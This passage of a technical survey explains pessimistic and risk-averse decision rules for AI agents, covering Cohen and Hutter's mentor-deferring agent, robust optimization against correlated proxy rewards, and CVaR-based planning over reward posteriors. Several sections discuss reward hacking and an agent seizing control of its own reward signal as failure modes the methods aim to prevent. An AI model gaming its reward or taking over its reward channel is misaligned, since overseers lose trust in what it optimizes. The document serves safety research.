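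How often the agent defers depends on what it thinks the mentor might achieve. A mentor who follows the base distribution earns at most 5.85 on average, less than the 7 that C guarantees, so the agent with β = 0.95 never defers. The agent sometimes defers to a mentor who always takes E. If we rescale the rewards so that −80 becomes 0 and 20 becomes 1, C is worth 0.87, and E is worth 1 under Fine. With a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent then defers at about 6% of steps. If one trial of E settles the question, the agent afterwards either takes E itself or, if the mentor's trial produced the worst case, stays with C.

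### Events without precedent

The main safety theorem limits the probability that the agent's own choice ever causes a given event for the first time:

probability ≤ (1 − β) / w.

Here w is the prior probability of the doctored world, the copy of the true world that gives no reward once the event has happened. The limit approaches zero as β approaches 1.

The theorem makes three main assumptions. First, the agent's collection of models must include the true world. Second, the collection must include every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and recognizing the event must also fit within those limits. This ensures that the collection includes the doctored world. Third, the agent's actual rewards must stay above some positive minimum. In the five-action example, the designers wouldn't have to invent Trap, because a large enough collection already contains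 worlds in which taking E is disastrous.

The proof tracks the probability of the doctored world. Until the event happens, this world makes exactly the same predictions as the true world, so Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The chance that the true world's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%, so the doctored world is also unlikely to lose much of its probability before the event. As long as its probability stays above 1 − β, the agent must keep it, because the models the agent discards have a total probability of less than 1 − β. Any policy that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers a policy with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, the mentor chooses.

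Suppose the true world has a prior probability of 0.2 and the doctored world 0.02. The agent then causes the event with probability at most 5% if β = 0.999, and at most 0.5% if β = 0.9999. More complicated events require far more pessimism. Under a prior that halves a world's probability for every extra bit in its description, an event that takes 30 bits to describe makes the doctored world about a billion times less probable than the true one. Keeping the risk below 1% then requires β to be within about two trillionths of 1.

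Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first. This can raise the probability of the true world to near 1, but it doesn't change how much less probable the doctored world is than the true one, so it helps little against complicated events. An agent with such a high β also keeps many other strange worlds, and a bad outcome in any one of them can be enough for it to reject a plan.

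The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do so unless the mentor takes the decisive step. Designers who fear an unknown catastrophe may accept this, but the agent cannot tell a catastrophe from a breakthrough.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing control of its own reward signal. The agent may find two worlds plausible, one in which its reward is whatever number somebody types at a keyboard and another in which its reward is how satisfied the operators are. Taking over the keyboard yields high reward only in the first world, so its worst-case value is low. The argument works only if both worlds are probable enough for the agent to keep considering them, and Cohen and Hutter do not consider the matter settled.

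### Matching the mentor

If the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models, then with probability 1 Cohen and Hutter's agent comes to match the mentor in the long run, and how often it defers to the mentor tends to zero.

The two results support each other. If a world model that is still plausible implies that the mentor would do clearly better, the agent keeps deferring with positive probability. Each time it defers, it observes the consequences of the mentor's behaviour, and the models it keeps become accurate about those consequences. Either the mentor turns out not to have the advantage, or the agent's worst-case estimate of the value of the mentor's policy rises until the agent can do as well by itself.

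The theorem always compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation. An agent can therefore satisfy it even after an early mistake has lost it nearly everything. Cohen and Hutter explain that no general limit on the total loss is possible, because some environments contain traps that the agent cannot escape.

An agent that just imitates the mentor could match it too. The argument for the pessimistic agent is that it may do much better, but Cohen and Hutter support this only with informal arguments and a toy example, the coin tosses. They expect that people often overlook patterns that are 99% certain given what those people have observed, and an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit these patterns. This is plausible, but β may have to be far higher than 0.99 for the safety theorem to be useful, and fewer patterns are that certain.

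### Computing the rule and doing without a mentor

Nobody can run this agent in full. With infinitely many models, it cannot calculate the posterior exactly, though it can approximate the posterior by checking models in order of prior probability. Planning is even harder, because Cohen and Hutter's algorithm examines every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a certain horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even if each step allowed only ten combinations of action, observation and reward, there would be 10⁴⁵⁹ sequences.

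Their algorithm also takes the minimum over world models anew at every step, whereas the agent's definition fixes one world for the whole future. Switching worlds partway is what made a bet on red look three times worse than it is, so the algorithm can be more cautious than the agent it approximates. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations will keep the agent's safety in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

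Without a mentor, a sufficiently pessimistic agent could start by taking any action, including E. No action has been tried yet, so the agent considers it possible that each first action leads to zero reward forever. Every policy then has the same worst-case value of zero, and the definition breaks ties arbitrarily.

Once the mentor has shown that some actions are safe, the agent can usually act without it, but the problem can return whenever the agent runs out of familiar options. Under the fault that makes A to D worth −30 each, suppose E is worth 8 under Fine and −72 under Trap. An agent with β = 0.95 and no mentor takes one of A to D and accepts −30 rather than risk −72 with E. If the familiar actions also had the lowest possible value in some kept world, the agent would again choose arbitrarily. If the mentor is a fixed routine, such as one for shutting down, no person needs to be on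 call, but the routine must still be safe in the emergency that triggers it.

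## Maximizing the worst case over possible rewards

Maxmin choice can also protect against a badly chosen reward. An agent may know exactly how the world works, or be free to experiment in a simulator, and still not know what the designers want. It can then apply maxmin to a set of rewards that might be the true one, instead of to a set of possible worlds.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

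To build the set of possible rewards, designers have to specify how a reasonable proxy relates to the true reward. Some researchers on robust Markov decision processes had assumed that the two differ by at most a fixed amount everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues object that in many realistic cases the difference is enormous in some situations. But the definition of a proxy still has to exclude some rewards. For example, an agent that maximizes the negative of the true reward does badly only because that reward was never a sensible proxy.

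They argue that designers usually imagine some typical behaviour and choose a reward that captures their goal there. A correlated proxy is therefore one whose correlation with the true reward, r, is above zero over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits:

r = average of (proxy − its mean) × (true reward − its mean) / (product of their standard deviations).

All the averages are taken under the reference policy, so the two rewards can differ without limit in situations that policy never reaches, and by a large amount in situations it rarely reaches.

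In the five-action example, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.99 under Fine and −0.26 under Trap. D makes up only 5% of past behaviour, but the proxy's error on D under Trap is large enough to make the correlation negative. Under the full definition, the maximizer's disaster with E under Trap is therefore due to a bad proxy, not reward hacking. The proxy correlates better with the true reward when a bad action is rarer. If people took D only 0.5% of the time and A correspondingly more often, the correlation under Trap would be 0.69, and the proxy would qualify.

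### How the worst reward produces a chi-squared penalty

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, allow the true reward to be any reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. They also fix the true reward's mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, but their values do not affect which policy is best. If these are set to 0 and 1, a policy's value is its improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. Let P be the proxy, normalized in the same way.

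They find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers and confirm the answer with a geometric argument, which is easier to follow:

1. Every reward in the set equals r × P + √(1 − r²) × U, where U has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with P under the reference policy. The adversary can choose only U.
2. Let z be the average of P under the new policy. The first part of the reward then contributes r × z, whatever the adversary does.
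3. The new policy's density ratio equals 1 + z × P + W, where W is the part that the proxy does not explain. The average of U under the new policy equals the average of W × U under the reference policy, because U has no correlation with the rest.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is never lower than minus the standard deviation of W. The adversary reaches that limit by making U proportional to −W, which lowers the reward of actions that the new policy takes more often than their proxy reward explains.
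5. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of the density ratio, which is z² plus the variance of W. The standard deviation of W is therefore √(χ² − z²).

The worst-case improvement is

r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²).

If the true reward is in the set, the policy's actual improvement is at least this large. An agent that maximizes the expression therefore maximizes a guaranteed improvement, and copying the reference policy guarantees an improvement of 0.

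Laidlaw and colleagues had already proposed a similar method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. A policy's occupancy is how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Penalizing changes in occupancy discourages small changes in action that lead to very different situations. In their experiments, it led to higher true reward than penalizing changes in action alone.

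Liu and colleagues give the penalty more weight than ORPO does, especially when the correlation r is low. Relative to the normalized proxy reward, the weight is √(1 − r²)/r, compared with √(1 − r²) in ORPO. At r = 0.9 the weights are 0.48 and 0.44, and at r = 0.3 they are 3.18 and 0.95. Liu and colleagues also subtract z² inside the square root, so there is no penalty for a change that the proxy fully explains.

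Such a change makes the density ratios rise linearly with the proxy reward. In the five-action example, an agent can take B with probability 0.375, C with 0.375 and D with 0.25. The ratios for A to D are then 0, 1.25, 2.5 and 5, rising by 1.25 for every point of proxy reward. W is zero, so the adversary cannot reduce the policy's improvement. The table compares this policy with others by their worst-case improvement.

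| Policy | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.14 | −1.21 |
| Always D | 1.47 | −1.09 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 0.99 | −0.15 |
| B 37.5%, C 37.5%, D 25% | 1.16 | 0.64 |

The straight-line policy is the best one for any r up to 0.77. At r = 0.9, the best policy takes D 68% of the time and C 32%, for a worst-case improvement of 1.52. Always taking C does badly at r = 0.5 because the set of possible rewards doesn't reflect that both hypotheses agree on C's value. The agent knows only C's proxy reward and base probability.

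### Options the reference policy never takes

Each condition on the set is an average under the reference policy that gives E no weight, so the adversary can give E any reward. Even a policy that takes E once in a million choices therefore has no lower limit on its worst case, and Liu and colleagues' theorem covers only policies that stay inside the support.

This rule meets the strictest version of the first requirement, that unsupported estimates do not influence the agent's choice. It fails the third, that missing data do not count as proof of harm, because the agent would refuse E even if every familiar action became disastrous.

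The rule is absolute only if the agent can tell which options are outside the support. In large environments, Liu and colleagues estimate density ratios with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. They found that ORPO's original code hardly trained this network, and that the resulting policies sometimes visited situations that the reference policy never did. Training the discriminator more reduced those visits. But in two of their tasks it detected no such visits under any method, and they suspect that it may have missed some.

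### Five simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues compared max-min training with ORPO on five tasks:

- In Traffic, self-driving cars merge with human drivers, and the proxy uses speed in place of commute time.
- In Pandemic, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- In Glucose, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy measures expected cost instead of health risk.
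- In Tomato, the agent waters plants, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In the language-model task, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The worst-case columns below use the formula above, with the r that Liu and colleagues chose for each task. True rewards are in each task's own units, and higher is better throughout.

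| Task | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

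Max-min training had the better worst case in all five tasks, but ORPO earned more true reward in three of them. ORPO had an advantage in that comparison because its tuning used the true reward, which designers would not normally have. In Pandemic, max-min training did better than the reference policy and ORPO did worse.

All the worst-case scores are negative. Copying the reference policy would score 0, so an exact solution could never score below 0. Either the training stopped far from the best policy or the estimated density ratios were badly wrong. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an improvement for any of these policies. Their gains in true reward show only that they scored much higher under the actual rewards than under the worst ones in the set.

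The scores also leave out the options that the reference policy never visited. In Tomato, the max-min policy spent about 0.001% of its time on such options, and a version of ORPO with a better-trained discriminator spent 0.003%. With those options excluded, the ORPO version had the better worst case, at −1.09. Max-min has the better worst case only if an unvisited option can be worse than about −13,500 standard deviations. The data contain no information about how bad unvisited options can be, so they cannot establish which method is more robust in Tomato.

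Results also varied greatly with r. In Traffic, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Max-min training did worse than the reference policy at seven of them, compared with two for ORPO. The lowest r gave the lowest true reward, though in theory it should make the agent most careful about leaving the reference policy.

They chose the r with the best worst-case score, but each r defines a different set, so the scores are not fully comparable. For future use, they suggest a better method, which is to obtain the true reward for a sample of ordinary behaviour and estimate the correlation from that. With 100 independent examples and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.63, and a cautious designer could use 0.34.

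### Rewards built from known features

Many of the rewards in such a large set are implausible. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a narrower set, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and the adversary can choose only the weights, which cannot be negative. In Traffic, the features were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars.

Against this adversary, the policy trained on the narrower set had a worst-case score of 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. The general max-min policy scored −0.06 and −1.11, and ORPO scored −0.69 and −2.41. The policy trained on the narrower set also earned more true reward than the general one in both tasks, with −675 in Traffic and −9.9 in Pandemic. Designers can use the adversary's weights to see which features a policy neglects. In Traffic, the adversary put most of the weight on the distance between cars.

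The positive scores depend on having the right features. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the features of the true reward, including commute time and political cost, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

If the set contains only linear rewards, the possible weights also limit how bad an untried option such as E can be, provided that E's features are known and the familiar actions vary enough in those features. Liu and colleagues' method requires the visited behaviour to vary in every feature. The agent can then consider E, but its estimate of the danger depends on the assumptions that the reward is linear and that no relevant feature is missing.

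### Why best-of-N sampling gets worse

By Huang and colleagues' lower bound for language models, any method can lose at least ε√C/4, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base model and C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. More computation cannot remove this loss, because it comes from the reward model's errors.

Best-of-N sampling may do worse than this limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, they prove that its loss is at most

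C × log(1/ε)/N + ε × √N.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparison policy's. The second term grows with N, because the risk of picking an overrated response rises. N sets both how widely the agent searches and how far it can depart from the base model, so designers cannot increase one without increasing the other.

Even with the best N, the loss in some cases is proportional to ε^(2/3) rather than ε. If ε is 0.001, the loss is 0.01 instead of 0.001, again ignoring constants. But best-of-N comes close to the limit when the comparison policy's largest density ratio is not much higher than its average one.

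### A sampler that separates search from caution

Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, maximizes the proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. The solution multiplies each response's base probability by

the larger of 0 and (score − λ)/β,

where λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. The program draws N responses to estimate λ. It then goes through a sample of responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, stopping at the first one it accepts.

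In the five-action example, β = 0.8 gives λ = 5 and multipliers of 0, 1.25, 2.5 and 5 for A to D. The result is the same straight-line policy that leaves the adversary powerless in Liu and colleagues' set. The program always accepts D, accepts C half the time and B a quarter of the time, and never accepts A, so it needs five draws on average.

For this sampler, the loss is at most a constant times

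ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal ε√C, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. This value does not depend on N, so once the sample is large enough, increasing it further does not weaken the guarantee. Designers still have to choose β without knowing ε and C exactly. A penalty based on KL divergence cannot achieve the same guarantee for any β. Sampling under that penalty also takes much more computation, because the number of draws can grow exponentially rather than linearly with 1/β.

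Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam collection, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The base model was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and both methods could use up to 8,192 responses. Each cell shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, first for the chi-squared sampler and then for best-of-N.

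| Task | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion) | Llama (3 billion) | ArmoRM (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The sampler did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the sampler, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but not the best N for best-of-N. The results therefore support the claim that the sampler avoids the losses from too large an N, but not the claim that it beats a well-tuned best-of-N.

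Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because the tasks grade each answer only as right or wrong. The best policy then draws at random from the correct answers, and its density ratio is the same for all of them. The largest ratio therefore equals the average, and in that case best-of-N is nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference on tasks that also grade the reasoning, such as writing proofs.

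### Reward models trained to be pessimistic

Instead of restricting the policy, designers can build the caution into the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from the fact that many reward models explain the same human preferences about equally well. They look for one that gives little credit to the policy that exploits it. Their method, PET, minimizes

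(score of the best policy − score of a reference policy) + β × (error on the human preferences),

where the reward model in training gives both scores. Without the error term, the model could give the best policy an absurdly low score. A larger β keeps the model closer to the data.

Training a policy and a reward model against each other is often unstable. Xu and colleagues avoid this by considering only best-of-N policies. For any reward model, the best-of-N policy that scores highest is the one that uses that model to pick its responses, so they can find it just by sampling. At each step, they draw 64 responses per prompt and train the reward model to lower the highest-scoring response's score relative to a reference response, while still fitting the preferences.

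Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using models with one billion parameters and a larger language model as the judge. With best-of-64 sampling, the judge preferred the selected summary to a human-written one 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic one. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

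| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking and the pessimistic one did not. The policy trained on the pessimistic model moved very far from the reference policy and still wrote good summaries, so moving far does not by itself make the result bad. But the best result with the pessimistic model was only 0.6 points above the best with the ordinary one. In a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic model led more clearly, scoring 98.3 against 95.0 for the best alternative.

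The guarantee for PET mainly assumes that the network can represent the true reward and that the data cover the comparison policy. The bound on the loss then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded preferences. But if rewards range from −R to R, the bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which already exceeds 22,000 at R = 5, so the bound may be far too loose to certify a particular model.

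PET does not ban responses outside the data, because a neural network cannot easily lower the score of one response without affecting similar ones. This lets the policy move further than a chi-squared penalty would, but the policy's safety away from the data then depends on how the network happens to generalize.

### The set decides how cautious the agent is

Knowing that a method is called robust doesn't help much in predicting what it will do. The table shows which action maxmin selects in the five-action example for each of five sets of possible true rewards.

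| Possible true rewards | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Within 3 points of the proxy on every action | E |
| Fine and Trap | C |
| Correlation of 0.9 with the proxy | D 68%, C 32% |
| A fixed correlation between 0 and 0.77 | B 37.5%, C 37.5%, D 25% |
| Mean squared error of at most 4.05 under the base distribution | B 33%, A 27%, C 25%, D 14% |

With the first set, the adversary lowers every action's reward by 3 points. All policies lose the same amount, so the ranking does not change and the agent takes E, as a plain maximizer would. Replacing 3 with 300 makes the set much larger but does not make the agent more cautious.

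The last set uses Huang and colleagues' measure of error. A policy's worst value over this set is its proxy reward minus ε√C, because the adversary puts the errors where the density ratios are highest. A limit of 4.05 is just large enough to include Trap's error of 9 on D. The agent is more cautious than with the correlated sets but doesn't settle on C, because it doesn't know that C's estimate is reliable.

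The size of a set is therefore a poor guide to how it affects behaviour. Lowering the correlation from 0.7 to 0.1 weakens the guarantee but doesn't change the best policy, while adding Trap to a set that contains only Fine moves the agent from E to C. The adversary can change the agent's choice only if it can lower the value of some options more than others.

Whether the agent accepts E depends on how the set constrains the rewards of untried actions. A limit on the error for every action makes E acceptable, but no check of past behaviour could establish such a limit. A correlation or a mean squared error can be estimated from past behaviour, but it puts no bound on E's reward, so the agent must refuse E. Features or a neural network can connect E to familiar actions, and the agent's caution then depends on whether that connection holds.

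## Risk aversion over a Bayesian posterior

Maxmin ignores how probable each hypothesis is. A risk-neutral Bayesian weighs each hypothesis by its posterior probability, meaning its probability after updating on the data, and takes the action with the highest mean value. In the five-action example, that action is E, which has a mean of 12 and a 10% risk of −60. A risk-averse Bayesian starts from the same probabilities but gives the bad hypotheses extra weight.

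### Two measures of risk

The most common way to add that weight is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst fraction α (alpha) of outcomes. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, define it for values of any kind as the highest result, over all thresholds z, of

z − (average shortfall below z)/α.

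With α = 1 this is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the worst outcome.

In the example, Trap makes up the worst 10% of outcomes for D and E. If α is at least 0.1, the worst fraction α includes all of Trap and a part of Fine with probability α − 0.1. The CVaR of D is then 10 × (α − 0.1)/α, or 10 − 1/α, and that of E is 20 − 8/α. The CVaR of C is 7 at any α.

| α | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
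| 0.1 | 7 | 0 | −60 | C |
| 0.25 | 7 | 6 | −12 | C |
| 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 4 | D |
| 0.8 | 7 | 8.75 | 10 | E |
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 12 | E |

The agent chooses C for α up to 1/3, D for α between 1/3 and 0.7, and E for α above 0.7. At α = 0.5, it acts as a risk-neutral agent would if Trap were twice as probable.

Value at risk, an older measure, is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction α, whereas CVaR is the average within that fraction. With α = 0.2, the value at risk of E is 20, and it would still be 20 if E were worth −6,000 under Trap. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR because value at risk does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are, and because finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard when the reward is uncertain.

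The exponential or entropic risk measure takes every outcome into account but gives the bad ones exponentially more weight:

−(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(−θ × value)).

The constant θ (theta) sets how risk-averse the agent is. In the example, the agent chooses E when θ is below about 0.009, D when θ is between that and about 0.25, and C when θ is higher. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that this measure, unlike CVaR, is differentiable everywhere, which suits methods that improve a policy in small steps.

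The entropic measure can be far more sensitive than CVaR to rare disasters. Suppose Trap had a probability of one in a million and E were worth −6,000 under it. With α = 0.5, the CVaR of E would be 19.99, and the agent would take E. With θ = 0.005, which is mild enough for the agent to take E in the original example, the entropic value would be about −3,237. One far-fetched hypothesis can therefore determine an entropic agent's choice, much as it can under maxmin, while a CVaR agent with a moderate α nearly ignores it.

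An agent using either measure can still choose an untried action. When the fault makes A to D worth −30 each, E is worth 8 under Fine and −72 under Trap. The CVaR of E is then 8 − 8/α, so the agent tries E if α is above 0.21. But a software error that raised E's value under both hypotheses would also make the agent favor E, so risk aversion fails the requirement that unsupported estimates not attract the agent to an action.

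### Chance and ignorance under one measure

The values in the example are already averages over chance, so the CVaR above concerns only ignorance about which hypothesis is true. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, apply a single risk measure to both chance and ignorance. Earlier risk-averse methods for offline reinforcement learning used one technique to keep the agent near its data and another to make it avoid gambles. The paper's algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of models of the environment and simulates experience with them, making bad transitions more likely than the models predict. Where data are missing, the models' predictions differ, so simulated results vary widely and the agent learns to avoid those regions. 1R2R did well on standard deterministic tasks and outperformed existing methods on risk-sensitive objectives in random environments.

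The drawback is that the agent also avoids well-documented actions with variable results. In one demonstration by Rigter and colleagues, each action is a number. A neutral agent chose 1, which lay outside the data. The risk-averse agent chose −0.35 over 0.4, the recorded action with the highest average, because the results of 0.4 varied more. More data would not remove this aversion. If C yielded 14 or 0 with equal probability, its CVaR over single results would be 0 for any α up to 0.5, even after a million trials had confirmed the average of 7.

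Applying one risk measure to both chance and ignorance can also make the agent less sensitive to ignorance. Rigter and colleagues show that, when both kinds of uncertainty are normally distributed, their variances add. With α = 0.1, the CVaR is the mean minus about 1.75 × √(chance² + ignorance²), where both terms are standard deviations. For an action with fixed results, ignorance with a standard deviation of 3 lowers the CVaR by 5.3 points. If chance already contributes a standard deviation of 10, the same ignorance lowers it by only 0.8 points, so the agent hardly distinguishes a tested gamble from an untested one.

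The two kinds of uncertainty also differ when a choice is repeated, because chance averages out over many choices and ignorance does not. Rigter and colleagues merge the ensemble into one average model, in which each transition is a fresh draw. There, Trap would hold for only about ten of a hundred choices of E, so a CVaR of the total return would not reflect the danger that it holds for all of them. They instead apply the measure at every step, so the agent's ignorance still lowers its estimate of the return each time.

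Designers who want caution only about uncertainty over which hypothesis is true can average over chance outcomes within each hypothesis and then apply the risk measure across hypotheses. Brown and colleagues do this for uncertain reward functions.

### Planning with inferred rewards

A posterior over rewards has to come from some evidence about what the designers want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use the proxy reward itself as that evidence. They assume that designers tend to write a proxy that works well in the environment they have in mind, so that the probability of a proxy is proportional to

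exp(β × true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training),

where β measures how good the designers are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, prefer dirt paths and stay off the grass. The training map has no lava, and the proxy reward doesn't account for it. A robot that takes the proxy literally may drive straight through lava on a new map. With their method, the robot reasons that a reward with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. The proxy therefore gives it no evidence that lava is harmless, and a risk-averse robot goes around it.

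Their robot draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample, rather than using CVaR. The sample size affects how cautious the robot is, because a small sample, like a small ensemble, can leave out a hypothesis such as Trap. The minimum keeps falling as the sample grows and includes rarer hypotheses, whereas an estimate of CVaR converges.

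The robot can take the minimum over the sampled rewards once for the whole path or separately at each step. The per-step version is more conservative, because a different reward can be the worst one at each step, but it worked better in tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suggest this is because no single sampled reward then has to be low for every type of terrain.

Either version also needs a reference point for measuring reward. Adding a constant to the features of every option doesn't change how the options compare under any single reward, but it can change which option has the best worst case. If the designers happen to give one option features that are all zero, that option is worth 0 under every reward, and the robot picks it over any alternative that has a negative value under even one sampled reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards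 relative to the average behaviour in training, which resembles a comparison with the base distribution.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the robot on maps with 5% lava. It avoided the lava even when it had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when the designers had built the proxy on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, which can mistake lava for a target. They acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect it will be essential for the robot to ask the designer follow-up questions.

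*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate proxy reward for each environment and combines the proxies into one posterior. The robot then plans with the mean reward, which is simple but, as stated in the paper, ignores the uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) returns to risk-averse planning over such a posterior.

Brown and colleagues offer a range of options between the neutral and the fully cautious agent. They infer the posterior from demonstrations, and their agent maximizes

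λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

In the five-action example with α = 0.1, the agent takes C for λ up to 0.78, D for λ from 0.78 to 0.95, and E above that. A linear program finds the best policy in polynomial time, and problems with thousands of situations took a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Inferring the posterior can take much longer.

In one test, an agent decided when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive, especially for old machines. The risk-neutral agent never replaced anything. The most cautious agent, which considered only the worst 1% of outcomes, always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of younger ones. Intermediate values of λ lowered average reward slightly and improved CVaR a lot.

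In another test, a demonstrator crossed a grid on white squares only, which left the penalty for red squares uncertain. The most cautious agent took a short cut through a red square, because white squares probably carried a penalty too and a long detour was therefore also risky. An agent that is risk-averse over a posterior can thus still choose the unfamiliar. A second version of the agent applied CVaR to its advantage over the demonstrator instead of its total reward, and at λ = 0 it avoided red completely. Both versions had better worst outcomes than an earlier maxmin method, which stayed off red but wandered because it was also designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of square.

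*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* explains that an agent compared with a demonstrator can still depart from a poor demonstrator where posterior uncertainty is low, and imitate where it is high.

### Whole returns and single steps

When an agent makes several decisions, designers can apply a risk measure to the total return or to each step in turn. The two approaches can lead to different choices. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives 10 or has to choose between a certain 6 and a gamble that pays 4 or 20 with equal probability. The agent uses CVaR with α = 0.5.

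Before the toss, the agent should plan to gamble. That plan yields 10 with probability 1/2 and 4 or 20 with probability 1/4 each. The worst half of these outcomes is split equally between 4 and 10, so it averages 7, compared with 6 if the agent plans to take the certain payment. But if the coin gives the agent the choice, the worst half of the gamble is 4, so the agent prefers the certain 6. It abandons its plan although nothing unexpected has happened. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes a more extreme case, in which a decision-maker considers one option riskier today but knows that the other will look riskier tomorrow whatever happens.

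An agent that applies CVaR at each step works backward. It values the choice at 6, and the worst half of 6 and 10 is also 6. It sticks to its plan but gives up the better CVaR of 7. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) favours this approach because it keeps plans consistent and allows dynamic programming. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that the best policy then depends only on the current situation, whereas the best policy for the total return may also depend on what happened earlier.

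A drawback of applying a risk measure at each step is that caution builds up. If an agent tosses a fair coin twice and earns 10 for each head, the worst half of the distribution of totals averages 5. Applying the same measure at each toss gives 0, because the worst half of each toss is tails, which earns nothing.

Consistency is also a weak test of whether a risk measure is sensible. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs step-by-step risk measures under which that policy is consistent.

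A popular compromise from 2015 keeps the CVaR of the total return but calculates it in steps, tracking how much of the risk allowance α remains. Hau and colleagues proved that this works for evaluating a fixed policy but not for choosing one. In the coin example, the method gives a best value of 7.71, although no policy achieves more than 7. The calculation assumes the agent can choose a different action for each possible division of the risk between the two sides of the coin, but the agent must settle on one policy. At the division the method selects, the gamble and the certain payment are tied, so the agent may choose the certain payment and end up with 6.

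Several later algorithms, including one for Bayesian agents, contained the same error. Methods that track the reward accumulated so far do not have this problem. Neither does Brown and colleagues' linear program, because it chooses the whole policy at once.

### The case for neutrality

Risk-averse and risk-neutral agents differ most when they must commit to one choice. If an agent can learn from the results, an uncertain action also has value as an experiment. Ni and colleagues argue in a position paper that an agent that keeps learning needs memory, a willingness to try uncertain actions, and the ability to correct itself. A risk-neutral Bayesian agent acquires all three by maximizing its mean return over many steps, because its future choices can depend on what it observes.

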